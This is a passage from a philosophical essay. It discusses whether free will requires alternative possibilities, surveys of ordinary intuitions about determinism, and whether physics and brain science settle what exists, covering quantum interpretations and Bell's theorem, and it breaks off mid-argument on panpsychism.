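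In everyday life, both sides would say that Ted could have stayed on the sofa but could not have jumped over the house. Compatibilists think this difference would remain in a deterministic world, because only the jump is beyond Ted's strength. Incompatibilists think Ted could do neither in such a world, because the past would rule out staying on the sofa as surely as gravity rules out the jump.

### Does freedom require alternatives?

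Even if Ted had no alternative, he may still have been free. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for something he could not have avoided. Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) used a version of his thought experiment in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* In their version, Martin is deciding whether to kill his friend Adam, who is having an affair with Martin's wife. Scientists have secretly had a chip implanted in Martin's brain. They will let him make up his own mind, but if he decides against murder, they will use the chip to change his decision. Martin decides to kill Adam and does it, and the scientists never interfere.

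Martin was going to kill Adam one way or another. But he seems just as much to blame as he would have been without the chip, since the chip did nothing.

The main objection is that Martin had an alternative, because he could have decided not to kill Adam, if only for a moment. To remove that alternative, the scientists would have to act before he decided, by watching for an earlier sign of what he was about to do. Robert Kane and David Widerker pointed out that this creates a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, something before the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Martin is to blame. If it doesn't, Martin could still have decided otherwise after the sign appeared.

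Frankfurt's defenders have replied with more elaborate cases. Some also argue that a brief chance to begin deciding differently is too slight to explain why Martin is responsible for murder. This seems right when, for instance, all Martin could have done differently was blush, but it is less convincing when he could have decided to spare Adam's life.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

The two sides may seem to mean different things by "free". Chalmers describes a verbal dispute, roughly, as one that arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. In his example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they have said that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but is never behind it, they have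 nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence, stated without it, that the two sides still disagree about. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, so that reasonable people who came to agree about it would also agree about the original question. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

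Suppose the world is deterministic and Ted drinks the last beer after promising to save it for a friend. Without using the term "free will", a compatibilist might say that Ted drank the beer because he wanted to, that nobody forced him, and that he would have left it if he had cared more about his promise, so he deserves blame. An incompatibilist might accept everything except the conclusion. She would add that the past and the laws of nature had already guaranteed that Ted would drink the beer, and that nobody deserves blame for what they could not avoid. They agree about how Ted came to drink the beer, but they still disagree about whether he deserves blame, and they may also disagree about whether he could have left the beer alone.

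Another pair might agree that the friend is entitled to reproach Ted and expect an apology, and that nobody should make Ted suffer just because he deserves it. One of them says that this much responsibility is enough for free will, and the other says that free will requires more. If we ban the phrase "free will", they have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers thinks that some philosophers' disputes about free will are substantive and others are only verbal. P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may disagree about moral responsibility itself, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and disagree only about the phrase "free will". For van Inwagen and John Martin Fischer, the more important question is what a person could have done. So whether a dispute about free will is verbal depends on who is having it. Some of the disagreement in the PhilPapers surveys may be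 only verbal, since respondents chose between the names of positions.

We can repeat the test by banning "deserve" and "blame", and then "fair" and "ought". Eventually the two sides will have no words left for their disagreement, but they may still disagree. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would stop people from stating their moral disagreements without resolving them. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with especially basic concepts. If desert is one of them, then for some people the dispute about what free will is comes down to a normative question that they cannot put in simpler terms.

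A variation on the test gives each meaning its own name. We could call the ability to do what one wants freedom₁, and the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices freedom₂. The two sides can then ask which of the two is necessary for moral responsibility. In *Free will as an open scientific problem*, Balaguer recommends something similar for anyone who wants to know how people make decisions. Just as astronomers can find out what the solar system is like without settling what "planet" means, researchers can invent exact terms and study decisions directly.

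This is good advice for researchers, and it helps the division thesis, because researchers can study the facts and leave the meaning of the word to others. But eventually someone will ask whether the results show that we have free will. As Chalmers says of "murder" and "torture", what a word covers can seriously affect people's lives. If newspapers reported that nobody has free will, many readers would probably conclude that nobody deserves punishment, even if the researchers had shown only that nobody has freedom₂.

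### Asking people what they mean

If people share an ordinary concept of free will, asking them may reveal it. Philosophers on both sides had long claimed that common sense supported them. Kane wrote that most ordinary people begin as "natural incompatibilists", and William Lycan called compatibilism "the default position". Nahmias, Morris and colleagues pointed out in *Surveying Freedom* (2005) that nobody had systematically tested these claims.

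The team, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, surveyed undergraduates who had not studied the free will problem. They avoided the word "determinism", which many students had taken to mean the opposite of free will. In one story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the state of everything in the world in 2150. It works out that Jeremy, who won't be born for another 20 years, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Other students read that Jeremy would save a child from a burning building or go jogging.

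| What Jeremy does | He acted of his own free will | He could have chosen not to |
|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | 43% |

Each percentage comes from a separate group of only 14 to 22 students, so 76% is 16 of 21 students. Most students said that Jeremy saved the child freely, but most of those in a different group, who were asked whether he could have chosen not to, said that he couldn't. Some students may agree with Frankfurt that freedom doesn't require alternatives.

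A second story made the causes of behaviour more obvious. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. A selfish family adopts Fred, and a kind family adopts Barney. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000, which Fred keeps and Barney returns. Of 34 students, 26 (again 76%) said that both men acted of their own free will.

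Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got very different results by asking a more abstract question. They described a Universe A, in which past events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. They asked one group of students whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Another group read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burned down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he could be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

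Nichols and Knobe suspected that Bill's crime provoked an emotional reaction. To test this, they compared two other inhabitants of Universe A, a rapist and a man who cheats on his taxes. Most students said the rapist could be fully responsible but the tax cheat could not. Nichols and Knobe think strong emotion most likely keeps people from applying their own incompatibilist theory. But they allow that emotion may be part of how people normally judge responsibility. If so, the answers about Bill would be the better guide to what people think. When they pointed out the conflict to 19 students and asked them to resolve it, 10 gave the incompatibilist answer and 9 the compatibilist one.

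These were all American undergraduates. Hannikainen's team surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half read a version of Bill's story set in a deterministic universe, and the rest read about Martin and the chip. Of those who understood the story they read, 47% said that Bill acted freely and 82% said that Martin did. People still blamed Bill, with an average rating of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.9 for Martin. So some people seem willing to blame a man they think did not act freely.

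People in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East generally blamed Martin more than Bill, while people in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia blamed the two about equally. Across cultures, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were slightly less likely to say that Bill acted freely.

The 82% result does not resolve Kane and Widerker's dilemma for Frankfurt. Respondents knew that Martin could at first have decided against murder, and they may have called him free for that reason.

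### Do people understand determinism?

Hannikainen and colleagues excluded 31% of the people who read about Bill because they denied that earlier events had brought about the murder, although the story said that earlier events bring about everything. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, think the problem goes much deeper. They gave people the stories about Universe A and the supercomputer and looked for three mistakes:

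- What people want and believe has no effect on what they do.
- John would have eaten French fries no matter what he tried to do.
- John could have chosen differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same.

Of 585 respondents, 475 (81%) made at least one of these mistakes. The second mistake is to confuse determinism with fate. In a related study by Murray's team, 556 people each read one of seven stories. Only 16 drew all three correct inferences about determinism, and 190 drew none.

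The mistakes undermine evidence for both sides. People who think that John's desires make no difference have good reason to deny that he is free, but they are not reacting to determinism. People who think that he could have chosen differently in the same circumstances may call him free because they have imagined a world that isn't deterministic.

Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that the strange answers reveal what people really believe. When he and others ask about a deterministic universe, people say a computer's output would still depend on its data and code, but a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values. They think someone in that universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but not resist it. Knobe takes this as an extreme form of incompatibilism rather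 than a misunderstanding of the story.

Samuel Murray replied that many people give inconsistent answers. They agree, for example, that a person will do something no matter what and that there is a slight chance he won't. Murray thinks that people who haven't studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Neither proposed a test that would decide between these explanations, and Murray granted that inconsistent answers alone don't show that people lack a concept. A review of the experiments by Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, also found that people seem to have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions.

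Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, avoided some of these problems by asking an easier question. To see whether ordinary speakers share Sapolsky's assumption that a free act must come from neurons unaffected by their past, they asked 197 Americans about people under various influences:

| Influence | Agreed that the person has free will |
|---|---|
| Taste in films that people don't fully control | 92% |
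| An advertisement for holidays in Hawaii | 87% |
| A gene that makes graduating from college 5% more likely | 79% |
| Neurons needed for seeing colour | 73% |
| A drug that forces a man to keep a stranger's $20 | 18% |

This is good evidence that most people don't share Sapolsky's definition. It doesn't show that they are compatibilists, because a gene that raises someone's chance of graduating by 5% doesn't determine whether they graduate. Sapolsky could say that his argument concerns all the influences on a person combined, and nobody asked the respondents about that.

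The ordinary concept may also be more complicated than either side has assumed. Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, announced Andrew James Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, which develops the idea that our concept of free will is conditional, meaning that what free will requires depends on what the world is like. People might insist on undetermined choices if such choices exist, but settle for less if they don't. Nahmias and colleagues had considered a similar possibility in 2005. If the concept is conditional, we can't fully answer the conceptual question about free will until we have answered an empirical one.

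### What could a majority show?

If better surveys found that most people understand determinism and still think it is compatible with free will, Kane would have been wrong about ordinary people, and incompatibilists could no longer rely on common sense. Nahmias and colleagues say that this would shift the burden of proof. Incompatibilists would also have to explain why anyone should care about the kind of freedom they have in mind.

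But a majority can be wrong about more than what a word means. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. A survey of whalers might have supported his use of "fish", but it could not have established how whales breathe. People also make systematic mistakes with concepts they use every day. They often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is wrong however many people believe it. Similarly, a survey could show that most people accept rule Beta, but not that Beta is valid.

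Researchers could avoid many of the misreadings by surveying only trained philosophers, but philosophers might then be studying a technical concept of their own. Nahmias and colleagues object that such a concept would be of little use if it were unconnected to how other people praise and blame each other.

Surveys can show how people use the phrase "free will", which is an empirical part of the question "What is free will?" People may well use the phrase inconsistently, and if they do, somebody still has to decide how to deal with the inconsistency.

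### Choosing what to mean

The philosopher Manuel Vargas thinks we should decide what "free will" means by asking what we need the concept for. In *Building Better Beings* (2013) and earlier work, he separates what people ordinarily think about free will from what they ought to think about it. He believes that ordinary thinking is at least partly incompatibilist and attributes powers to people that we have no good reason to believe they have. His view is called revisionism because he would revise the concept rather than conclude, as a sceptic would, that there is no free will.

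People sometimes keep a concept after discovering that part of it was mistaken. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists who split the atom did not conclude that atoms had never existed. Chemists, however, stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, because nothing did enough of what phlogiston was supposed to do.

According to Vargas, the concept of free will mainly serves to support our practices of praising and blaming. He thinks these practices are justified because, over time, they help people recognise moral reasons and act on them. Free will, in the revised sense, is the capacity to recognise and act on such reasons in one's circumstances. Ted has it if he can see that his promise to his friend is a reason to leave the beer and can act on that reason. He could have this capacity in a deterministic world.

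Surveys still matter on this view, because we can't tell how much a theory revises the ordinary concept without knowing what that concept is. Nahmias and colleagues note that Vargas makes this point himself. Vargas and Verschure both gave up the uncaused part of free will, but only Vargas bases the revision on a moral argument about what blame is for.

A sceptic can object that Vargas has changed the subject. A prisoner who asks whether she acted freely may want to know whether she deserves to be there, and telling her that blaming people tends to improve them doesn't answer that. Vargas can reply that the new concept serves enough of the old one's purposes to deserve the name. But people will disagree about which purposes are essential. Those who think that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it will want a more demanding concept than those who mainly want offenders to do better.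 The two groups could agree about every brain recording, every survey and the validity of Beta, and still choose different concepts.

The choice would also depend on some facts. If psychologists found that blame mostly makes people resentful without making them more responsive to moral reasons, Vargas would lose his justification for the practices his concept is supposed to support.

If we choose what "free will" means partly by what we value, then whether free will exists also depends partly on what we value. This conflicts with the existence claim, under which that question was supposed to be left to science. Revisionism is therefore a problem for the division thesis, even though a defender of the thesis might welcome it for turning a troublesome "what is" question into one about values, which philosophers already handle under the thesis.

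## Does science settle what exists?

A defender of the existence claim could say that free will is an unfair test of it. If what counts as free will depends partly on what people value, nobody should expect scientists to settle whether it exists. They should do much better with planets and particles. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune by pointing a telescope where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unknown planet must be, and they did not need a philosopher to interpret the result.

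Electrons are a harder case, because nobody can see one. Physicists believe in them because theories that include electrons explain what people do see. *Do Philosophers Feel Bad For You?* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a dispute between the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder and the philosopher Philip Goff. Hossenfelder holds that "science cannot make any statements about the existence of something we can't observe". Goff asked what was wrong with believing in electrons on the grounds that they are part of a good explanation.

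Both views make it harder to claim that science settles what exists. If Hossenfelder is right, physicists can predict how our instruments will behave but can't tell us whether electrons exist. They can tell us if Goff is right, but only by judging which explanation is best, and people who agree about every observation can still disagree about that.

### Finding out what a theory commits us to

W. V. Quine proposed in *On What There Is* (1948) that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables have to stand for if the theory is true. In logical form, "Some dogs are white" means that there is an x such that x is a dog and x is white, which is true only if x can stand for a white dog. Saying it therefore commits us to white dogs but not to a further thing called "doghood". In the same way, if we say that there are prime numbers larger than a million, we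 commit ourselves to the existence of numbers.

Applying the rule takes some work. Biologists who say that some species can interbreed are committed to the existence of species as well as animals, unless someone can express the same claim without referring to species. So scientists supply the theory, and a philosopher, or a scientist with an interest in logic, works out what would have to exist for it to be true.

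We can't tell from the rule which theory is true. Quine thought we should choose an ontology as physicists choose a theory, by finding the simplest scheme that fits our experience. He therefore saw no border between science and ontology. This gives the existence claim some support, since no question about what exists would lie outside science in his broad sense. But science in that sense includes the philosopher's part of the work. Quine also admitted that two schemes can each be simpler in a different way. We could keep the list of things that exist short by describing our experience only as sensations, such as a series of brownish glimpses. Or we could say that we keep seeing the same penny, which makes the experience much easier to organise. He thought both schemes deserved to be developed.

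Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, divided questions about existence into two kinds. To talk about some kind of thing, we need what he called a linguistic framework, a way of speaking with rules for deciding what to accept. We ask internal questions within a framework. For example, historians can investigate whether King Arthur lived, and anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can find a prime number greater than a hundred. External questions are about the framework as a whole, such as whether physical things or numbers are real at all. Carnap thought these questions have no true or false answers, and that people who ask them are really facing a practical decision about whether to use the framework.

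Carnap gave the example of the numbers physicists use for positions in space. Every measurement gives a rational number, which can be written as a fraction, so no experiment would conflict with a physics that used only fractions. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would then have no length, because √2 is not a fraction. Physicists use the real numbers, which include √2, because the mathematics is simpler. Observations can still make one choice more sensible than another. He imagined a séance at which a ball moves out of a sealed box. If people confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that this had happened, it might be advisable to use four dimensions of space.

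Carnap's view is probably the best defence of the claim that science settles what exists. On his view, every real question about what exists goes to scientists, historians or mathematicians, and philosophers can only give advice about language. But scientists can settle what exists only after someone has chosen a linguistic framework, and that choice depends partly on what people want the framework for.

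Quine didn't think the two kinds of question could be kept apart. When physicists adopted Einstein's curved geometry, they changed how they talked about space and also seem to have learned something about it. Many philosophers believe that Quine refuted Carnap, but Price (1997) argues in *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics* that this is too strong. He finds a weaker and a stronger doctrine in Carnap and points out that Quine accepted a version of the weaker one.

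The disagreement matters most when two theories fit the same observations but differ about what exists, a situation physicists have faced for about a century. A follower of Carnap could treat the choice between the theories as a choice of language, while a follower of Quine would believe the simpler one, if either is simpler.

### Is the world deterministic?

Whether quantum mechanics has refuted determinism, as people often say, depends on what happens in a measurement, and physicists disagree about that.

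Arroyo and Arenhart (2020), in *Floating Free from Physics*, explain the problem with a simple experiment. A source sends out one photon, or particle of light, at a time. The photon meets a half-silvered mirror, beyond which there are two paths with a detector at the end of each. Physicists describe the photon with a wave function, ψ:

ψ = (1/√2)ψ₁ + (1/√2)ψ₂

Here ψ₁ is the state in which the first detector clicks and ψ₂ is the state in which the second one does. A combination like this is called a superposition. The probability of each state is the square of the number in front of it, (1/√2)² = 1/2, and each detector does click about half the time.

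If the experimenters use a second half-silvered mirror to bring the paths back together, they can arrange for every photon to reach the same detector. If they then block one path, some photons start arriving at the other detector. So the result depends on both paths, even though only one photon is in the apparatus at a time. This is hard to explain if each photon just takes one path or the other.

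The main accounts of what happens in the simpler version, without the second mirror, are very different.

| Account | What exists | What happens at the detectors | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory with collapse | A wave function that collapses when someone makes a measurement | One clicks, at random | No |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles with definite positions, and a wave that guides them | The particle's starting position fixes which one clicks | Yes |
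| Many worlds | A wave function that never collapses and has many branches | Both click, in different branches | Yes |
| Spontaneous collapse | A wave function that sometimes collapses by itself | One clicks, at random | No |

Between measurements, the wave function changes according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger found in 1926. The equation is normally deterministic. Quantum mechanics is perfectly deterministic if the wave function always follows this equation and describes physical systems completely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on causal determinism.

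The standard theory adds an interruption, the collapse, but it is hard to say what causes it. A detector is made of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to it too and put it in a superposition of clicking and not clicking. Eugene Wigner suggested that the observer's consciousness causes the collapse. Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, usually avoid the problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, they take the quantum state to summarise what we can expect from measurements rather than describe the physical system.

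In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that there is no collapse, an idea later known as many worlds. In his account, both detectors click and the experimenter also branches, so each of her successors sees only one click. The process isn't random, though it looks random to someone inside a branch.

In David Bohm's theory of 1952, a particle takes one path while its wave takes both. If we knew exactly where the particle started, we could work out which detector it would reach. Bohmians assume that the starting positions vary between runs exactly as the standard quantum probabilities require. The theory implies that if this holds at the start, it continues to hold, so Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics predict the same statistics. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, point out that even perfect unpredictability is compatible with determinism at a deeper level.

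Wuthrich (2010) considers a purer example, Edward Nelson's theory, in which particles also have definite positions but move partly at random. If it really matches Bohm's theory in every prediction, no experiment could distinguish a deterministic world of particles from an indeterministic one. We might still prefer one theory, but only for reasons such as simplicity.

Spontaneous collapse theories are different because they change Schrödinger's equation. In the best-known version, which GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, a single particle collapses about once every 300 million years. An object of 10²³ particles, roughly the number of atoms in a few grams of carbon, would have about ten million collapses a second. So particles on their own almost always follow the usual equation, but a cat never stays in a superposition of two places.

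Physicists can test collapse theories. If these theories are right, experimenters should fail to keep sufficiently large objects in superpositions, however carefully they isolate them. The collapses should also jolt charged particles and make them give off faint radiation. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that they had found no sign of such radiation with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, which ruled out the simplest version of a theory in which gravity causes collapse. Evidence of spontaneous collapse would count heavily against both Bohmian mechanics and many worlds, but never finding any would not help anyone choose between the two.

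### What do physicists believe?

In 2025, a hundred years after Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, *Nature* asked physicists how they interpret the theory. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s report, gives the results. *Nature* sent the survey to over 15,000 people who had recently published work on quantum mechanics, and to those attending a centenary meeting. More than 1,100 responded.

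The Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36%. Another 17% chose interpretations that treat quantum mechanics as only about information or knowledge, 15% chose many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

They were just as divided about particular questions. On the wave function, 36% said it represents something real, 47% said it is a useful tool and 8% said it describes subjective beliefs about outcomes. Asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both of two slits in a screen, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% said the question was meaningless. Physicists who chose Copenhagen did not all mean the same thing by it, since 29% of them thought the wave function was real and 63% thought it was only information.

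Most of those invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually interested in the subject. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that physicists have settled what quantum mechanics shows about the world. The most popular view among the physicists had much less support than compatibilism has among philosophers, although surveys with more options tend to divide people more.

The question may still belong to physicists, who have dealt with underdetermination before. Hendrik Lorentz believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, and his mature theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special theory of relativity, so no experiment could decide between the two theories. Physicists gave up the ether anyway because it added nothing to the predictions, and few people would call this a philosophical decision that physicists had no right to make.

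Simplicity is less helpful here. Supporters of many worlds need only Schrödinger's equation, but they must accept a vast number of worlds that we can probably never visit. Bohmians need only one world, but they add an equation for the particles and must accept that an event in one place can instantly affect a distant particle. Quine described this kind of double standard. The physicist Renato Renner told *Nature* that the choice is "a very deeply emotional thing".

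Some physicists think particular results already favour one interpretation. When Google announced its Willow quantum chip in 2024, Hartmut Neven, who founded the company's quantum laboratory, said that its speed lent credence to the idea that computation occurs in parallel universes. But Bohmians would predict the same output in the same time. In 2025 a group argued that the measured speed of particles tunnelling through barriers did not fit Bohm's theory. Bohmians can reply that their theory predicts the same measurement results as the standard theory, so a result that agrees with the standard theory cannot count against theirs.

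A better theory might settle the question. Three-quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, which does not describe gravity. If only one interpretation could be extended to gravity, that would be a good scientific reason to believe it. But the new theory might also have several possible interpretations.

### How Bell turned a philosophical dispute into an experiment

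The best evidence for the existence claim also comes from quantum mechanics. Einstein believed that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and that quantum mechanics leaves these properties out. Bohr disagreed. Both men accepted the theory's predictions, so for decades it seemed that no observation could affect the dispute. In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at CERN, proved that a view like Einstein's has consequences that experimenters can check.

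In a typical version, a source sends one photon to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice measures hers with one of two settings, a or a′, and Bob uses b or b′. Each result is either +1 or −1. E(a, b) is the average of Alice's result multiplied by Bob's when they use settings a and b. It is 1 if they always get the same result, −1 if they always get opposite results, and 0 if they agree half the time. The experimenters combine four of these averages:

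S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

Suppose that each pair of photons leaves the source with a fixed result for every setting. Call Alice's two results A and A′, and Bob's B and B′. Each pair then contributes

A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are different, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The total for any pair is therefore 2 or −2, and the average over many pairs has to lie somewhere between those values:

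|S| ≤ 2

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for suitable photons. If θ is the angle between Alice's and Bob's polarising filters, E = cos 2θ. Alice can use angles of 0° and 45°, and Bob 22.5° and −22.5°. In three of the four combinations the filters are 22.5° apart, so E is cos 45°, or about 0.707. In the fourth, a′ with b′, they are 67.5° apart and E is about −0.707. So

S = 4 × 0.707… = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

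The size of the difference shows in a game that Alice and Bob win if their results match, except with settings a′ and b′, when they win if the results differ. If they choose the four combinations of settings equally often, they can win at most 75% of the time on average with photons that have fixed results, while quantum mechanics predicts about 85%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) describes experiments testing inequalities of this kind, which physicists began in the 1970s. Nearly all the results agreed with quantum mechanics. In every experiment before 2015, however, the detectors missed too many particles, a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results, or both. In 2015 experimenters ruled out both problems at once, and the results still violated the inequality. Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022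 Nobel Prize for work in this area.

This example seems to weaken Sarıhan's claim that evidence cannot settle a philosophical question. Einstein's picture of the world was as philosophical as any, and experiments have ruled out its most natural version. Nobody would have known what to measure without Bell's proof, but a proof could not have shown how the photons would behave.

What the experiments ruled out is a combination of assumptions. The short derivation above assumed that the results were fixed in advance, but Bell later showed that this is unnecessary. A more general proof needs three assumptions:

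- **Locality.** Let λ be the complete state of a pair when it leaves the source. Given λ, the chance of each result on Alice's side does not depend on Bob's setting or result, and the same holds for Bob. If s and t are their results, then p(s, t | a, b, λ) = p(s | a, λ) × p(t | b, λ).
- **Measurement independence.** The states of the pairs have no correlation with the settings that Alice and Bob will use.
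- **Single outcomes.** Each measurement has only one result.

At least one of these must be false. Bohmians give up locality, since in their theory Bob's setting can instantly affect Alice's particle. Supporters of many worlds deny that measurements have single outcomes. Determinism is not on the list, so the experiments do not refute it. Bell often pointed out that Bohm's deterministic theory works.

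Physicists often summarise the result by saying the world cannot be both "local" and "realist". The encyclopedia calls "realism" a misleading word for the assumption that results are fixed in advance, since the proof doesn't need that assumption. So people still disagree about what the experiments showed. At the centenary meeting in 2025, Zeilinger said, "There is no quantum world," and Aspect, who had shared the prize with him, said he disagreed.

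Someone who wants to keep both determinism and locality can reject measurement independence. Suppose the source happens to send photons that will give opposite results whenever Alice and Bob are about to use a′ and b′, and photons that will give the same result otherwise. S would then be 4, although nothing passed between the two sides. A weaker correlation of the same kind would give 2√2. Theories that explain the experiments this way are called superdeterministic.

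The correlation would have to exist however the experimenters chose the settings. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues chose them using the colour of light from two distant quasars, the nearer of which emitted its light almost eight billion years ago. Their measurements still violated the inequality. A superdeterminist can say that the correlation goes back even further, and no experiment could rule out one that goes back to the beginning of the universe.

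The main objection to superdeterminism is about method. Determinism alone gives us no reason to expect such correlations. In a drug trial, a deterministic computer program might decide which patients get the drug, and we assume that it will not keep picking the ones who were going to recover anyway. If we could reject this kind of assumption whenever a result was unwelcome, we would learn very little from any experiment. Defenders answer that the correlations might matter for entangled photons but not for patients, and they hope that their approach will also explain what happens in a measurement. To decide who is right, we have to judge how much we would lose by giving up an assumption that experimenters rely on everywhere else.

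### Does metaphysics get any support from science?

Some philosophers think that metaphysicians can share in the success of physics if they pay enough attention to it. James Ladyman and Don Ross set strict terms for this in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). According to Arroyo and Morganti's *The game of metaphysics* (2025), Ladyman and Ross would accept a metaphysical hypothesis only if it helps to unify different parts of science. By this standard, philosophers could usefully ask how the bonds that chemists describe are related to the electrons that physicists describe. They should stop asking whether a statue and the clay it is made of are one thing or two, unless the answer would connect some parts of science. In Ladyman and Ross's view, metaphysics that ignores science "fails to qualify as part of the enlightened pursuit of objective truth".

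This rule would give philosophers a secondary role in finding out what exists. They would still have some work, because a physicist and a chemist may each know their own subject without knowing how the two fit together. But the rule is neither an experimental result nor a hypothesis that unifies two sciences, so Ladyman and Ross have to defend it with an argument about which methods deserve our trust.

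Arroyo and Arenhart think physics gives metaphysics less support than this. They distinguish ontology, which lists what exists, from metaphysics, which is about what those things are like. They think physicists can provide the list, but only with the help of an interpretation. Someone who believes that consciousness causes collapse has to include consciousness, and someone who accepts many worlds has to include the worlds, but neither appears in the equations.

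Even a complete list of what exists would leave metaphysical questions open. If consciousness causes collapse, we can still ask what consciousness is. Philosophers ask whether electrons are individuals, as people are, or more like the pounds in a bank account. We can count those pounds, but it makes no sense to ask which is which. Exchanging two electrons makes no difference to anything we can measure, so either answer fits the physics. Arroyo and Arenhart conclude that metaphysics "floats free" of physics. Philosophers can add metaphysical theories to physics, but the success of physics is no evidence for what they add.

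This conclusion supports the existence claim a little, because it takes the list of what exists from an interpreted physical theory. But most of the disagreement in the *Nature* survey was about which interpretation to accept, so anyone who wants the list has to choose an interpretation first.

In *Naturalism Beyond the Limits of Science* (2023), Nina Emery defends a closer connection between science and metaphysics. She starts from the view, which she thinks most metaphysicians share, that nobody should accept a metaphysical theory that conflicts with our best science. She argues that the reason for this view must be that scientists have good methods for finding out what the world is like, and that metaphysicians should therefore use the same methods, such as looking for the best explanation. Anyone who believes these methods lead scientists to the truth should then expect them to lead metaphysicians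 to the truth as well.

Arroyo and Morganti (2025), in *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis*, call this the parity thesis and write it as

N → (R(s) ↔ R(m))

Naturalism is the view that metaphysics should be continuous with science. Trusting science means holding that we have good reason to think our best scientific theories are on the way to the truth, and trusting metaphysics means holding the same about our best metaphysical theories. They agree that a naturalist who trusts metaphysics should also trust science, since metaphysical claims are further from the evidence than scientific ones. But they deny that a naturalist who trusts science has to trust metaphysics.

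They seem to be right about this. One of the main reasons to believe in electrons is that physicists who assumed they exist made surprising predictions that came true. Nobody has made a successful prediction by assuming that electrons are individuals. Scientists and metaphysicians may both prefer simple explanations, but scientists can often find out later whether a simple explanation was wrong. Emery could reply that the choice between Bohmian mechanics and many worlds is no easier to check, and that physicists treat it as a serious question about the world. That is a fair point, but it may be a reason to have less confidence in either interpretation rather than more confidence in metaphysics.

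Arroyo and Morganti suggest that metaphysicians could treat their theories as useful fictions. A physicist at a particle accelerator surely believes, while she works, that there are particles in the machine. Outside the laboratory, she may decline to say whether the particles really exist as her theory describes them. Similarly, a philosopher could work out in detail what the world would be like if electrons were individuals, and learn something about the options, without believing that electrons are individuals.

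If they are right, the existence claim is wrong about many of these questions because nobody, including scientists, has answered them. Perhaps nobody can.

### Does brain science show that everything is physical?

The same problem arises with consciousness. Philosophers still argue about whether brain science favours physicalism, or materialism, the view that everything is physical, including the mind. Walter Veit and Richard Yetter Chappell, for example, argued about this in January 2026. Many people assume that neuroscientists have shown physicalism to be true, because injuries and anaesthetics affect consciousness by affecting the brain.

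In *Is consciousness everywhere?*, Veit (2026) criticises panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of reality. He calls it a beautiful idea but says this doesn't make it true. He also says panpsychists want us to revolutionise or abandon physics, and compares their popularity to what happened when Darwinian biology threatened people's cherished beliefs about human uniqueness.

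Goff, one of the panpsychists whom Veit criticises, thinks that the evidence is neutral. Goff (2023), in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research*, argues that materialism, panpsychism and dualism are empirically equivalent, at least in some forms. Suppose that neuroscientists find a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever someone is in pain. Goff explained in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018) how each side would describe it:

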